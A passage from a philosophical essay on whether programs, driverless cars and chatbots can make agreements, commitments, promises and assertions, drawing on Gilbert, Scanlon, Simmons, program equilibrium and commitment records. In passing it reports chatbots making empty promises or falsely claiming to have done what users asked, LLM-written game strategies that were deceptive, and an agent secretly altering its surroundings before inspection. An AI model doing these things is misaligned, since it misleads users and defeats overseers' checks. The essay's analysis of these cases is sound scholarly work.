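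Bratman's account requires a lot of a program's psychology but no moral capacities. Two pricing programs can follow strategies that fit together perfectly without either representing a joint activity, let alone the other's intention to take part in it. A program that modelled its partner's plans and adjusted its own to make the joint activity succeed would come closer to meeting Bratman's conditions. Even if it met them all, it would not owe its partner anything for that reason alone.

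### Obligations that come from reliance

According to T. M. Scanlon's principle of fidelity, reliance can create an obligation without a joint commitment. Suppose a man deliberately leads a woman to expect that he will do something unless she releases him. He knows that she wants to be sure of it, acts to assure her, and has good reason to think he has succeeded. Each knows all this about the other. He must then do it unless she releases him or he has some special justification for not doing it. The principle requires neither words nor an existing practice of promising.

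*A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*, by Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues, also discusses Scanlon's weaker principle of loss prevention. It applies to someone who has intentionally or negligently led another person to expect something of him, and who has reason to believe that she will suffer a significant loss if it does not happen. He must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, by warning her, doing what she expects or compensating her. A warning may therefore be enough to satisfy loss prevention, whereas fidelity requires him to keep his word.

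Gilbert doubts that reliance can explain agreement. If she regularly gives food to a homeless person near her house, he may come to depend on it, and she may then be morally required to continue. But she never decided to continue, and it does not follow that he has the standing to demand it. Agreements can also exist without reliance. In one of her examples, two friends agree that after one leaves the room, she will say "Bip" and the other will say "Bop". Neither cares whether this happens or will base any plans on it, yet Gilbert thinks they are bound. It sounds natural to say that a friend who keeps quiet has broken the agreement. It is less obvious that this friend has wronged anyone, and a defender of reliance could deny it.

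Andrighetto and colleagues try to extend their analysis from reliance to agreement proper. They point out that a lion that isn't hungry will leave a gazelle alone, but the gazelle does not have the lion's consent and should still be ready to run. In an agreement, the party that could interfere must intend not to and must value having that choice. The other party must accept that the choice belongs to the first and must rely on the consent. All of this must be common knowledge. A promise can bring these conditions about, but so can simply giving permission.

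The obligation comes from what they call the principle of Reliability. Anyone who intentionally leads another person to rely on a belief, or actively allows this, must warn her if the belief turns out to be false. If it is too late for a warning and the matter concerns his own conduct, he must do as she expects or compensate her. Actively allowing a belief means confirming it, not merely failing to deny it.

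It may seem to follow that nobody can agree by keeping silent, but Andrighetto and colleagues argue that silence sometimes confirms. Alice wants to borrow Bob's car on Monday. He never drives on Mondays, so she counts on having it. He knows this, she knows that he knows, and he says nothing. How much his silence tells her depends on how likely he would be to keep silent in either case:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silent if he is leaving the car) ÷ P(silent if he is taking it)

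Suppose Alice starts out 80% sure that Bob will leave the car, which is odds of 4 to 1. If he keeps silent 90% of the time when leaving it but only 30% of the time when taking it, his silence triples the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If he is equally likely to keep silent either way, his silence doesn't change the odds.

People rarely know such probabilities. Andrighetto and colleagues rely instead on confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. Bob shares this tendency, so he can see how Alice will take his silence. If Alice and Bob also assume that neither is hostile to the other, Bob's silence implies consent. In the journal version of the paper, Tummolini, Andrighetto and colleagues (2013) present these as two assumptions, one about how people interpret silence and one about what they value.

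The argument extends to conventions. When two drivers meet on a road where everyone keeps right, each expects the other to keep right, both know this, and neither says anything to the contrary. So each tacitly agrees to keep right and owes it to the other to do so. Lewis's definition of convention does not guarantee this obligation. The obligation matters most when interests change. Suppose Alice and Bob go to the cinema every Wednesday, and Bob goes only because he hopes she will fall in love with him. When he gives up hope, he has no interest in going, but he would still wrong her by leaving her waiting outside. An early enough warning would usually release him, so such an agreement is less binding than a promise or one of Gilbert's joint commitments.

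The appeal to confirmation bias is the weakest step in the argument. The bias explains why Alice feels entitled to the car, but it would be strange for a mistake in her reasoning to give Bob a duty. More plausibly, Bob owes her something because he knew she was relying on him and could easily have corrected her. But that sounds more like a duty to avoid causing harm than an agreement.

### What people would have agreed to

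Another theory, virtual bargaining, holds that people coordinate tacitly by imagining what they would have agreed to if they had negotiated, and then acting on it. Often several bargains would be equally good. *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* (Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two drivers who face each other and both want to turn across the other's path. Either could go first. If one suddenly slows down, the bargain in which that driver stops and the other goes becomes more likely, and that may be enough to settle it.

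In an experiment on how people choose between bargains, pairs played 30 rounds of a game without communicating. In each round, both players decided simultaneously whether to press a button. In the simpler version, if only one player pressed, that player gained 7 points and the other gained 3. If neither pressed, each gained 1, and if both pressed, each lost 1. So each pair did best when exactly one player pressed, but each player wanted to be that one. The game assigned one player red and the other blue, and a virtual die showed a colour before each round. The rules didn't connect the die to the button, but the players could use the colour to decide who would press.

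Many players seem to have done so. In the first experiment, with 125 participants, the die could also come up yellow. Players pressed an estimated 71.8% of the time when it showed their own colour, 57.6% when it showed yellow and 44.9% when it showed their partner's colour. The share of pairs in which exactly one player pressed rose from 47.5% in the first round to 67.8% in the last.

The second experiment, with 133 participants, varied the die. When it was always yellow and therefore useless as a signal, six pairs consistently took turns, and in five others, one player nearly always pressed and the other hardly ever did. When it was red or blue, five pairs used the colours, two took turns, and in three one player did all the pressing.

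Le Pargneux and colleagues then fitted a model to each player's choices. For every type of round, such as red rounds or odd-numbered rounds, the model keeps a running count that rises by 1 when the partner presses and falls by 1 when the partner does not. The attraction of pressing, *U*, and the probability of pressing are:

U = −(w₁ × count for odd or even) − (w₂ × count for colour)

P(press) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U))

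The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure how much the player attends to each pattern. For example, a player might ignore whether a round is odd or even and give colour a weight of 0.5. If her partner has pressed in all four red rounds so far, the count for red is 4, *U* is −2, and the probability that she presses in the next red round is about 12%. If he has held back in all four blue rounds, the probability that she presses in the next blue round is about 88%.

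In the second experiment, this model correctly predicted 73.6% of choices on average, against 59.7% for a simpler learning model in which players repeat what has earned them points. The first experiment was less decisive, with figures of 67.0% and 61.5%, and the simpler model was the best fit for more players on the measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily.

However, the equations describe a counting rule, with no bargain or common goal. The rule is much like that of the car that keeps to whichever side oncoming traffic uses, and a fixed program could follow it. The experiments are good evidence that people look for patterns that a fair arrangement could use, but weaker evidence that people think of the pattern as something agreed. They did not test whether players felt wronged when a partner abandoned it. A hypothetical agreement also doesn't bind anyone by itself, since a man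 who would have lent his neighbour a ladder if she had asked has not agreed to lend it.

### When silence counts as consent

The chair of a board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The political philosopher A. John Simmons, who used a case like this in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), holds that the members have consented. On his view, silence counts as consent only if the silent party knows that someone is asking for its consent, has a reasonable time to object, and knows when that time ends. The party must also have a known and easy way to object, and objecting must not harm it too much.

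Suppose a supplier sends a message to a firm's scheduling program: "We will deliver on Thursday unless you object by noon." If the program has no way to object, it will store the message and do nothing, whatever day the supplier proposes. Its silence is therefore not consent, or even evidence that Thursday is convenient. The firm might still have consented, but only if somebody there knew that such messages were arriving and could have answered them.

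Now suppose the designers add a branch that checks the firm's calendar and sends an objection if there is a clash. If the branch catches nine clashes out of ten and never objects when there is no clash, silence makes the odds that Thursday is free ten times higher. The program has the time and the means to object, and can do so without penalty. It also detects that a message calls for an answer, although the sceptic will say that detecting this is not knowing it. Even someone who agrees with the sceptic can treat the branch as the firm's own means of objecting, much as if the firm had told a clerk to reply whenever there was a clash.

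Tacit agreement requires more than a way to object that the agent hardly ever uses. A language model can produce the words "I object", but if its training has made it accept almost every proposal, its failure to object is little more evidence of agreement than the silence of a program that cannot object.

Simmons and Gilbert disagree about whether people can agree to something when refusing would have harsh consequences. According to Gilbert, Simmons holds that people have not really agreed to anything if they appear to accept burdensome duties of citizenship, such as military service, when their only alternative is to emigrate. She thinks that even a coerced agreement can be genuine and binding. If a trickster gets Betty to sign a contract that she mistakes for a request for her autograph, she has agreed to nothing. If he holds a gun to her head, she does agree, because she decides to sign,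 though she may be justified in breaking the agreement later.

If Gilbert is right, the sceptic's second requirement, freedom to do otherwise, is too strong. The party only needs to have decided in favour of the arrangement. A program with no branch still doesn't meet this weaker requirement, because it is more like Betty signing her autograph than Betty at gunpoint.

### The slowing car

Suppose the driverless car at the crossing uses the planner that brakes conspicuously to show pedestrians that the car is yielding. The pedestrian steps out, and the car speeds up again.

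When a human driver brakes and a pedestrian steps out, the two might create a joint commitment, especially if the driver also nods. But Gilbert requires the parties to have the concept of a joint commitment, even if they could not define or name it. The car's planner has only an estimate of how strongly the pedestrian believes the car will yield, so the car has not agreed to anything. The firm that operates the car employs people who have the concept, but none of them knows this pedestrian exists, so it is hard to see how they and she could have common knowledge of each other's readiness to commit. If the car endangers her, she can complain about the danger, as any bystander could, but not about a broken agreement.

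The car plans to let the pedestrian cross and she plans to cross, so on Bratman's account their plans mesh until the car accelerates. They still do not share an intention if the car's planner treats her merely as a moving obstacle whose behaviour it can influence. Even if the planner did more, some further principle would have to explain why anyone had an obligation to her to stop.

Scanlon's principles apply to the firm. It chose a planner that leads pedestrians to expect the car to stop, and it knows that a pedestrian who relies on this could be badly hurt. The principle of loss prevention therefore requires the firm to make sure that the car either stops or warns her in time, since compensation would be a poor substitute for preventing the injury. The principle of fidelity is harder to apply, because the pedestrian would also have to know that the firm was trying to assure her. This condition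 would be much closer to being met if the firm had announced publicly that its cars always stop after braking in this way, and she had heard the announcement. The announcement would not change Gilbert's verdict on the car itself, because the planner would still lack the concept of a joint commitment.

The principle of Reliability also binds the firm, because the firm intentionally induced her to rely on the braking. But the case probably does not meet all of Andrighetto and colleagues' conditions for an agreement. She may not be able to tell whether the car is slowing for her, so its consent is not common knowledge. The car did not sound its horn when she stepped out, and she might take that silence as confirmation. Under Simmons's conditions, however, the silence is not consent, because she had not asked for any and a second or two is hardly a reasonable time in which to object.

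Virtual bargaining best supports the pedestrian's decision to cross. If she and the car could have negotiated, they might have agreed that the car would stop or that she would wait. By slowing down, the car made the first bargain much more likely, so she acted sensibly. When the car then accelerated, it departed from the bargain its behaviour had suggested, but the theory leaves open whether the car or anyone else wronged her.

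### Whether agreement needs understanding

The sceptic holds that a party to an agreement must understand what it is agreeing to. Gilbert largely supports this, since she finds it plausible that anyone who enters an agreement knows they are doing so. But she argues that making an agreement is fairly simple, and that even creatures that cannot judge the moral effect of their circumstances could do it. A program would still need to grasp the idea of being committed together with another party.

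Someone who thinks obligation comes from reliance might reply that even this requires too much of the parties. The pedestrian relied on the car because its behaviour gave her reason to, regardless of what the car understands.

But things can invite reliance without being parties to an agreement. If a traffic light sticks on green in every direction, drivers will rely on it and some of them will crash, but the light never agreed to keep the other traffic back. The drivers' complaint is against whoever was responsible for maintaining it. Scanlon's principles support this conclusion, since fidelity applies to someone who knows what another person wants and aims to assure her, and loss prevention applies to someone who acted intentionally or negligently. The reply therefore still requires understanding, but allows it to be found in the firm instead of the program, in which case the firm owes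 something to the pedestrian.

This works well for the conspicuous braking, because people designed it to be understood. It may not work as well for a learned policy. Suppose a car has learned in training to brake early at crossings because this saves energy, and pedestrians come to treat the braking as a sign that it will stop. If nobody at the firm intended or could have foreseen this, the principles apply to no one, although the pedestrians rely on the car just as much. The principles do apply once the firm notices that pedestrians are relying on the braking. If it then leaves the cars on the road without a warning, it is in much the same position as Bob, who knew that Alice was counting on him and said nothing.

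## Commitment: binding oneself, keeping to a plan, owing something to someone

A smoker who wants to stop might throw away his cigarettes, resolve never to buy more, or promise his daughter that he won't smoke again. People would call any of these a commitment. Throwing the cigarettes away removes the option of smoking until he can get more. The resolution gives him a plan to keep to. Only the promise gives someone else a claim on him, since his daughter can complain if he smokes and can also release him from the promise. Game theorists usually use "commitment" to mean removing options. Alonso (2024), in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, notes that philosophers of action associate commitment with intention, while writers on ethics associate it with endorsing a norm.

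A program can do very well by one of these standards and badly by another. The driverless car's planner had no concept of a joint commitment, but it could still bind itself or keep to a plan.

### Removing one's own options

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay that builds on Schelling's work on bargaining, uses a contest between two drivers to illustrate how an agent can bind itself. The drivers race straight at each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one of them visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or crash. She gains by giving up the option to swerve, but only if he sees her do it. If he doesn't, she has made a crash more likely without gaining anything.

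A fixed program easily meets the first requirement, that it cannot act otherwise. Tit-for-tat, for example, answers every defection with a defection, whatever the other player says. For others to know that a program is fixed in this way, they must be able to read it and have some reason to believe that it is the one that will run. If a seller publishes her pricing code but can replace it overnight, she has bound herself for a day at most.

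*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that simple automatic mechanisms can make good commitments because outsiders can see how they work. Others cannot rely on a learned policy, however rigid, if nobody can tell from its numerical settings what it will do. The essay mentions a worm with only 302 neurons that researchers still mostly did not understand after years of effort. It also notes that an agent could secretly change something in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection.

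The driver gave up a steering wheel, but a fixed program never had any other options to give up. It would be more accurate to say that the person who installed the program gave up her own options, and that the program is her means of commitment, as the missing wheel is the driver's. A program that could delete one of its own functions, and did so to reassure a partner, would be more like the driver.

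Self-binding creates no obligation to anyone in either case. The driver has promised nothing, and her opponent would be glad if she could steer again. Threats also depend on self-binding, and nobody is entitled to have a threat carried out.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, neither player can retaliate later, so each does better by defecting. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having each player submit a program. A computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can compare with their own text.

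Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), three other works describe the same program, the earliest from 1984. The table shows how this copy-checker does under the payoffs used earlier, with the row player's score first.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Copy-checker |
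|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Copy-checker** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit the copy-checker, the texts match and each player scores 3. If one submits anything else, the other's copy-checker defects, and the player who switched scores 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. But among these three programs, the copy-checker never does worse than constant defection, and it does better when the opponent is also a copy-checker.

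Tennenholtz also proved more generally that players can sustain any pair of average scores they could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, provided that each gets at least as much as the other could hold him down to. In this game that minimum is 1, because a player who defects always scores at least 1. The two players could therefore both submit a program that tells the first to toss a coin between cooperating and defecting, and the second always to cooperate. The first would average 4 and the second 1.5, but the second would get at most 1 by submitting a different program. Scores below the minimum, such as the 0 a round that ordinary Southampton members got against their leader, cannot be part of an equilibrium.

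The copy-checker is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it will defect against a version of itself that differs only by a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. Two players who both chose the copy-checker could end up with 1 each because one of them had typed his name in a comment at the top.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise copies the move the other program makes in a simulation against it. If the probability is 5%, an opponent that always defects averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. When two of Oesterheld's programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until a simulated program cooperates outright, which takes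 20 levels on average. Each program above it then copies that cooperation, so both players score 3. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs that work by simulation respond identically to opponents that act alike, so a stray comment in an opponent's code does no harm.

Language models can also write programs for such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others deceptive, so being able to read a program evidently does not guarantee understanding it.

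Tennenholtz suggests that such programs give an exact meaning to "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* similarly compares them to legal contracts, in which each side's commitment to honour the contract depends on the other's. The copy-checker also avoids the problem with Mike and Jane's conditional promises about the dog, which gave neither of them a reason to go first. Both programs compare the texts before either acts, so the two conditional undertakings take effect together, as they should in an agreement.

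The arrangement between the programs lacks other features of an agreement. Two people who have agreed to dance can also agree not to, but neither program can release the other once the computer is running. Neither can break the arrangement, so neither ever has anything to demand or forgive. Comparing two program texts is the same operation as comparing two copies of a telephone directory, so it hardly requires treating the other program as a party to an agreement.

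The players are better candidates for having made an agreement. The scheme fails if the two programs differ by even a single comment, so the players would normally have to settle the text beforehand, as the Southampton researchers settled their opening moves. If they had never met but had both copied the program from Tennenholtz's paper, they would have something closer to one of Lewis's conventions, since countless other texts would have worked as well and each player chose this one because he expected the other to. Oesterheld's program does not depend on a matching text, so cooperation between two such programs is weaker evidence of an agreement.

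### Keeping to a plan

An intention differs from a wish partly because people do not drop it at the first inconvenience. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), made this precise, both to specify how artificial agents should behave and to approximate a theory of human action. They built intention out of what they called a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal if:

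1. it believes that the goal is not yet a fact;
2. it wants the goal to become a fact later;
3. it will go on wanting this until it believes either that the goal is now a fact or that it never will be.

In a less strict version, the agent may also give up the goal when it no longer believes its reason for pursuing it. Intending an action means, roughly, having a persistent goal of knowingly performing it.

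A robot that has to take a parcel to room 12 might run a fixed program that tries the lift, then the ramp, and stops only when the parcel has arrived, no route is left or the sender has cancelled. If a stored entry such as "parcel not delivered" counts as a belief, the robot satisfies the definition even though its program is fixed. The car that always keeps right has no persistent goal, because it only follows a rule and would not look for another way to achieve anything if the rule failed.

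An agent can satisfy the definition and still give up its goals too easily. A robot that decided at every closed door that it could never reach the room would drop one goal after another without violating any of the conditions. One could require the robot's beliefs to be reasonable, but the account would then set a standard for what the robot ought to believe as well as describe what it does.

More importantly, nobody else has a say in whether the agent keeps its goal. If the robot mistakenly concludes that room 12 is empty and unreachable, its commitment ends, even if someone inside is waiting for the parcel. Cohen and Levesque's framework does allow one agent's intentions to depend on its beliefs about another's. For example, two robots carrying a table could each intend to keep lifting as long as it believed the other intended to. But if one put its end down, the other's intention would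 lapse, and neither would have grounds for complaint.

### Owing something without being able to do otherwise

A directed obligation is a duty owed to a particular party, who may demand performance or release the one who owes it. In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) discuss an objection to the idea that robots could have such obligations, which they call "But robots can't commit!". A commitment matters most when something more tempting turns up, but according to the objection, a robot cannot resist the option that its program values most. Its designers could make it value keeping its commitments above everything else, but it would then apparently keep them because of its programming and not because it had made a commitment. The rigidity that makes a program good at binding itself therefore also seems to make it unfit to owe anything to anyone.

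One reply is that programs fail when they don't do what their behaviour led others to expect. A program cannot depart from its code, but others may judge it by a different standard. The car that brakes and then speeds up does exactly what its planner computed, but people who saw it brake expected something else, and perhaps they have grounds for complaint. But drivers also expected the traffic light stuck on green to change, so the reply shows only that a program can fall short of a standard, not that it owes anyone better behaviour.

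Another reply is that determinism raises the same problem for people. If earlier causes fix everything people do, then in one sense nobody can do otherwise, yet people still owe each other money. Michael and Salice raise the question of whether human beings have free will but leave it open. Many philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism look at how a person responds to reasons. A borrower might have paid sooner if the lender had needed the money, or not at all if the lender had said to keep it. The parcel robot responds to cancellation, which is only a small part of responding to reasons, and the copy-checker responds only to the other program's text. On this view, the problem with a fixed program is that it responds to very few of the things that matter to an obligation, and a more elaborate one might respond to more of them.

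Someone who has removed her own options can still owe something. A tenant who sets up an automatic bank payment has made it harder to miss the rent, but she owes it until the landlord has been paid. If the payment fails, he will go to her, because she can explain, apologise and find the money elsewhere. The payment instruction can do none of this. It owes him nothing because it is not answerable, and giving it more options would not change that.

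### Commitments without a resolve behind them

Most people would say that a swindler who promises to repay a loan is bound by his promise even if he has no intention of keeping it. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman, 2022) explains this with three claims. Promising to do something expresses a resolution to do it. Resolving to do something commits one to doing it, other things being equal. Anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind takes on the commitments that normally come with that state, whether or not they are in it.

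If this is right, the sceptic cannot dismiss a machine's promise just because the machine has no resolve to keep it, since the swindler had none either. The third claim might also cover conduct. A car that brakes conspicuously to show it will let someone cross seems to express a resolve about as clearly as a driver who nods.

It is less clear that the resolve is the machine's. The sleeper who muttered about the Eiffel Tower expressed no resolve, but a chatbot's promise at least fits the conversation. It may be more like a recorded telephone message, "We promise to answer your call shortly", which expresses the company's resolve and commits the company. But a chatbot's operator has usually not seen the reply, so it is harder to say that the operator expressed anything. Löhr's worry that treating a chatbot as a proxy leaves nobody who holds the commitment therefore applies much more to the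 chatbot than to the recording.

Resolving to do something also differs from owing it to someone. Sophia, who decided to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, could free herself by changing her mind, but someone who has promised must ask to be released. If promising brings only the commitments of a resolve, this difference needs explaining, and Liberman's three claims do not explain it by themselves. So even if the parcel robot's persistent goal counts as a resolve, and its screen reads "On my way to room 12", the person in room 12 does not obviously gain the right to hold the robot to that.

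Michael and Salice avoid the question of whether robots can really owe anything. *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014), the first version of their proposal, considered how to design robots that engage in commitments. In the later paper, they distinguish strict commitment from a sense of commitment. Strict commitment requires one party to give an assurance and the other to acknowledge it, under conditions of common knowledge. A sense of commitment requires only that one party wants something and that a second party's contribution is crucial to it. The first has a sense that the second is committed to the extent that she expects his contribution because it is crucial to what she wants. The second has a sense that he is committed to the extent that his belief that she expects his contribution motivates him.

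They adapt an example from Gilbert, in which two factory workers, Polly and Pam, always smoke together on a balcony during their afternoon break. One day Polly doesn't appear. She might feel she owes Pam a slight explanation if they had been doing this for two or three weeks, and she would feel this more strongly after two or three years. The feeling would also be stronger if Pam had stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always had one, or if Pam had to climb five flights of stairs to reach the balcony. Repetition, reliance and effort can all strengthen the sense of commitment without anyone giving an assurance.

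People may react to machines in similar ways. Michael and Salice describe a man who feels obliged to play fetch because he has picked up a ball and his dog has come running, and another who gets angry with his phone when it fails to provide an address, as though it had betrayed him. On reflection, neither man would say there had been a commitment. Such reactions are useful to a designer, but they are poor evidence that a phone has obligations.

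Michael and Salice also ask how a robot could have a sense of commitment towards a person. The robot would have to act at least partly because it registered that the person expected it to. The driverless car would nearly meet this condition if its designers made it less likely to accelerate as its estimate of the pedestrian's confidence rose. The pedestrian would then be safer, but would have no more right to complain than before.

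### From private minds to public records

In the 1990s, engineers needed to agree on what messages between programs meant so that programs from different makers could work together. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), proposed a common language based on an earlier one from France Télécom. The language defined each message by the sender's state of mind. For example, a program could inform another that it was raining only if it believed that it was raining, believed that the other program did not believe this, and intended the other program to come to believe it.

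The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody could check whether a program complied with such a rule. One could check a program's beliefs if it stored them in an explicit list, but most practical programs don't. Without such a list, people can attribute any belief they like to the program, and its maker's claim that it complies is no better evidence than a note in the code saying that the program is correct.

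Singh also thought the rules unsuitable for business. They required sincerity, which no program can take for granted when negotiating with a rival. They also barred a program from telling its partner something it knew the partner already believed, so it could not close a deal by repeating the terms, as in "So the price is $5." The language had no basic message for making a promise, although a request or a statement could be made to stand in for one.

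He proposed defining messages by their public effects instead. Everyone can see that a program has sent an offer, and the rules of the system can specify what the program must do next, whatever its internal state. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language* agrees that outsiders generally cannot determine an autonomous program's beliefs and intentions. It describes definitions based on commitments as fully verifiable, but less well formalised and understood.

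This approach shows that programs can coordinate under rules about commitments without anyone first establishing that they understand. It does not refute the sceptic who thinks that agreement requires understanding. If one of two programs breaks the rules, an observer can tell which one did, but this does not settle whether it has wronged the other.

### One commitment from creation to discharge

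*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows Singh and others in treating a commitment as a record with six parts, ⟨*x*, *y*, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. If someone asks a digital assistant on Monday evening to remind them at nine the next morning to pay the rent, and it replies "I'll remind you", the record might look like this.

| Part | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| **Debtor (*x*)** | The assistant |
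| **Creditor (*y*)** | The user |
| **Condition (φ)** | It is 9:00 on Tuesday |
| **Action (α)** | Send the reminder |
| **Release (ρ)** | The user cancels the request |
| **Deadline (δ)** | 9:05 on Tuesday |

The reply creates the entry. If the assistant also sets the reminder in a scheduling tool during the same turn, Tang and colleagues call the commitment anchored. Nothing is due overnight, and if the user cancels, the commitment ends without fault. At 9:00 the condition holds and the assistant has to act. It discharges the commitment if it sends the reminder at 9:01, and has violated the commitment if it has sent nothing by 9:05. The message log and a clock are enough to establish all of this.

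Many chatbots could not keep such a promise because they do nothing between one user message and the next. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the chatbot's tools or setup could carry it out. When four fairly small models had no tools and no information about their setup, 45.9% of their responses contained an empty promise or a false claim to have done what the user asked. Tang and colleagues can detect an empty promise as soon as the chatbot makes it, but the user cannot and may go to bed expecting a reminder. It is therefore better to record the promise, even though it was impossible to keep, and to look for a debtor who could have prevented it, such as the operator who supplied a chatbot without a scheduler.

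Conduct alone could create an entry if the participants had a rule for it. In a warehouse with narrow aisles, the rule might be that any robot that drives into an aisle commits to leaving within 60 seconds, and owes this to whichever robot is waiting at the other end. Driving into the aisle would then create a complete entry without any message. But the rule makes this action part of an agreed code, like a nod at an auction, so the robot's behaviour is explicit.

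Without such a rule, someone has to infer the entry from the conduct. If the driverless car brakes early, an observer might record that it owes the pedestrian a clear crossing if she steps out, until she reaches the far kerb or waves the car on. This entry fills in all six parts, but the braking settled very few of them. Another observer might name the firm as the debtor, or record only a duty to warn her before moving off. Habits are also hard to record, because Polly's sense that she owes Pam an explanation grows over months, whereas an entry either exists or does not. A system could create one after, say, 20 shared breaks, but that number would come from its designers, not from anything Polly did.

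### Promises made by things

Promise theory, which the computer scientist Mark Burgess introduced in 2004 to describe software that manages itself, applies the word "promise" very widely. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) gives the example of a resistor whose coloured bands are enough to express a promise that its resistance is within 5% of 500 ohms. Engineers don't ask whether the resistor can think. Bergstra and Burgess regard promises as simpler than obligations and as better at reducing uncertainty about what something will do. If a component doesn't perform as promised, its buyers trust the next promise from the same source less.

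*Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) derives the theory from a single rule: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." An agent controls only its own behaviour, so its promises can constrain nothing else. One agent can influence another only if it offers something the other accepts, and only to the extent that the offer and the acceptance overlap. If a supplier offers to deliver from Monday to Wednesday and a shop accepts deliveries from Wednesday to Friday, they can count only on Wednesday. Burgess contrasts this with an imposition, such as throwing a ball at someone who has not agreed to catch it.

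Tang and colleagues adopt a similar rule from earlier work on commitments. Under this rule, a chatbot that cannot pass requests to staff makes an empty promise when it says that a colleague will call back. The rule still allows a firm to promise on its own behalf to honour whatever its program offers, and each offer then triggers that promise. The rule is harder to reconcile with Bergstra and Burgess's suggestion of imagining an intelligent agent that promises for an object with no intelligence. It would be simpler to say that the object's manufacturer makes a promise about its own products.

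Bergstra and Burgess reserve "implicit promise" for phrases such as "the promise of solar energy", where there need not be a promiser. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term in a sense more relevant to conduct. In this sense, the shape and position of a door handle promise that it will open the door, and a creature with eyes promises that it can see, although it never signed anything. Others may rely on such promises. By braking early, the car likewise promises the pedestrian that it will stop.

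A promise of this kind gives her much less than an ordinary one. Burgess holds that the receiving agent makes the final decision whether to rely on an offer, and that it should arrange alternatives in case the promise fails. This is sensible advice for a firm choosing between suppliers of computing services, but the pedestrian's only alternative is to wait. Burgess treats blame as a human assessment, which a community can formalise only as a norm or a law. On his account, she is responsible for deciding to step out, but the owner of an AI agent is ultimately responsible for what the agent does. If the car accelerates while she is crossing, she can turn to its owner, although the theory does not settle what the owner owes her.

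## Assertion and lying by machines, in words and by conduct

A visitor asks a museum guide how long she can stay, and he tells her that the museum closes at five. It closes at four, and she misses the gallery she came to see. She can complain to the guide that he told her something false. If she got the same answer from a recorded announcement, she can complain to the museum. If she got it from the chatbot on the museum's website, it is less clear whom she should complain to, or whether anyone told her anything.

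An assertion, like a promise, seems to make the speaker answerable to the hearer. The sceptic's requirements of understanding and answerability therefore apply to assertion too, but philosophers disagree about how much of either a speaker needs to assert something.

### What asserting requires of a speaker

Many philosophers think that a rule governs assertion, much as rules govern chess. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list the main candidates: one may assert only what one knows, what one believes, what one has good reason to believe, or what is true. If the guide misremembered in good faith, he followed the belief rule but broke the knowledge and truth rules. A parrot that squawked "closes at five" would break none of them, because the rule has to apply to whoever produces the words. Some of these philosophers think it applies only to speakers who understand it or intend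 to be bound by it.

On another account, to assert something is to take on a commitment. The guide must defend his claim with reasons if the visitor challenges it, avoid contradicting himself, and withdraw the claim if it proves unfounded. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, add that a speaker can be charged with error if the claim is false, and with something more serious if it was unjustified or a lie. On this account, then, a speaker must be someone others can hold responsible in these ways.

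Other philosophers start from the speaker's state of mind. A speaker might have to be able to believe or disbelieve what she says. This is more plausible than requiring her to believe it, which would make insincere assertion impossible. Paul Grice's account of meaning demands more. The guide must intend the visitor to believe that the museum closes at five, to recognise that intention, and to have that recognition as part of her reason for believing it. If he merely left an old timetable where she would find it, he might produce the same belief, but he would not have told her anything.

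In Robert Stalnaker's account, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground of a conversation, which is roughly what all the participants believe and can take for granted. Once the guide has answered, the visitor can say "Then I have two hours" without repeating when the museum closes. The guide has to keep track of what the visitor already accepts, so this account also requires some grasp of other minds.

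The recorded announcement meets none of these requirements and doesn't need to, because the person speaking in the recording met them. But nobody spoke or wrote the chatbot's sentence before the chatbot produced it.

### Signals and speech acts

Machines can communicate without asserting anything. Green and Michel use "signal" for any trait or behaviour that evolution or an engineer designed to convey information. The bright skin of an Amazonian tree frog signals to snakes and birds that it is poisonous. Similarly, a program designed to convey the information in its sentences signals whenever it produces one. Signals can be false. A mutant frog might be brightly coloured but harmless, and a chatbot's answer might signal the wrong closing time.

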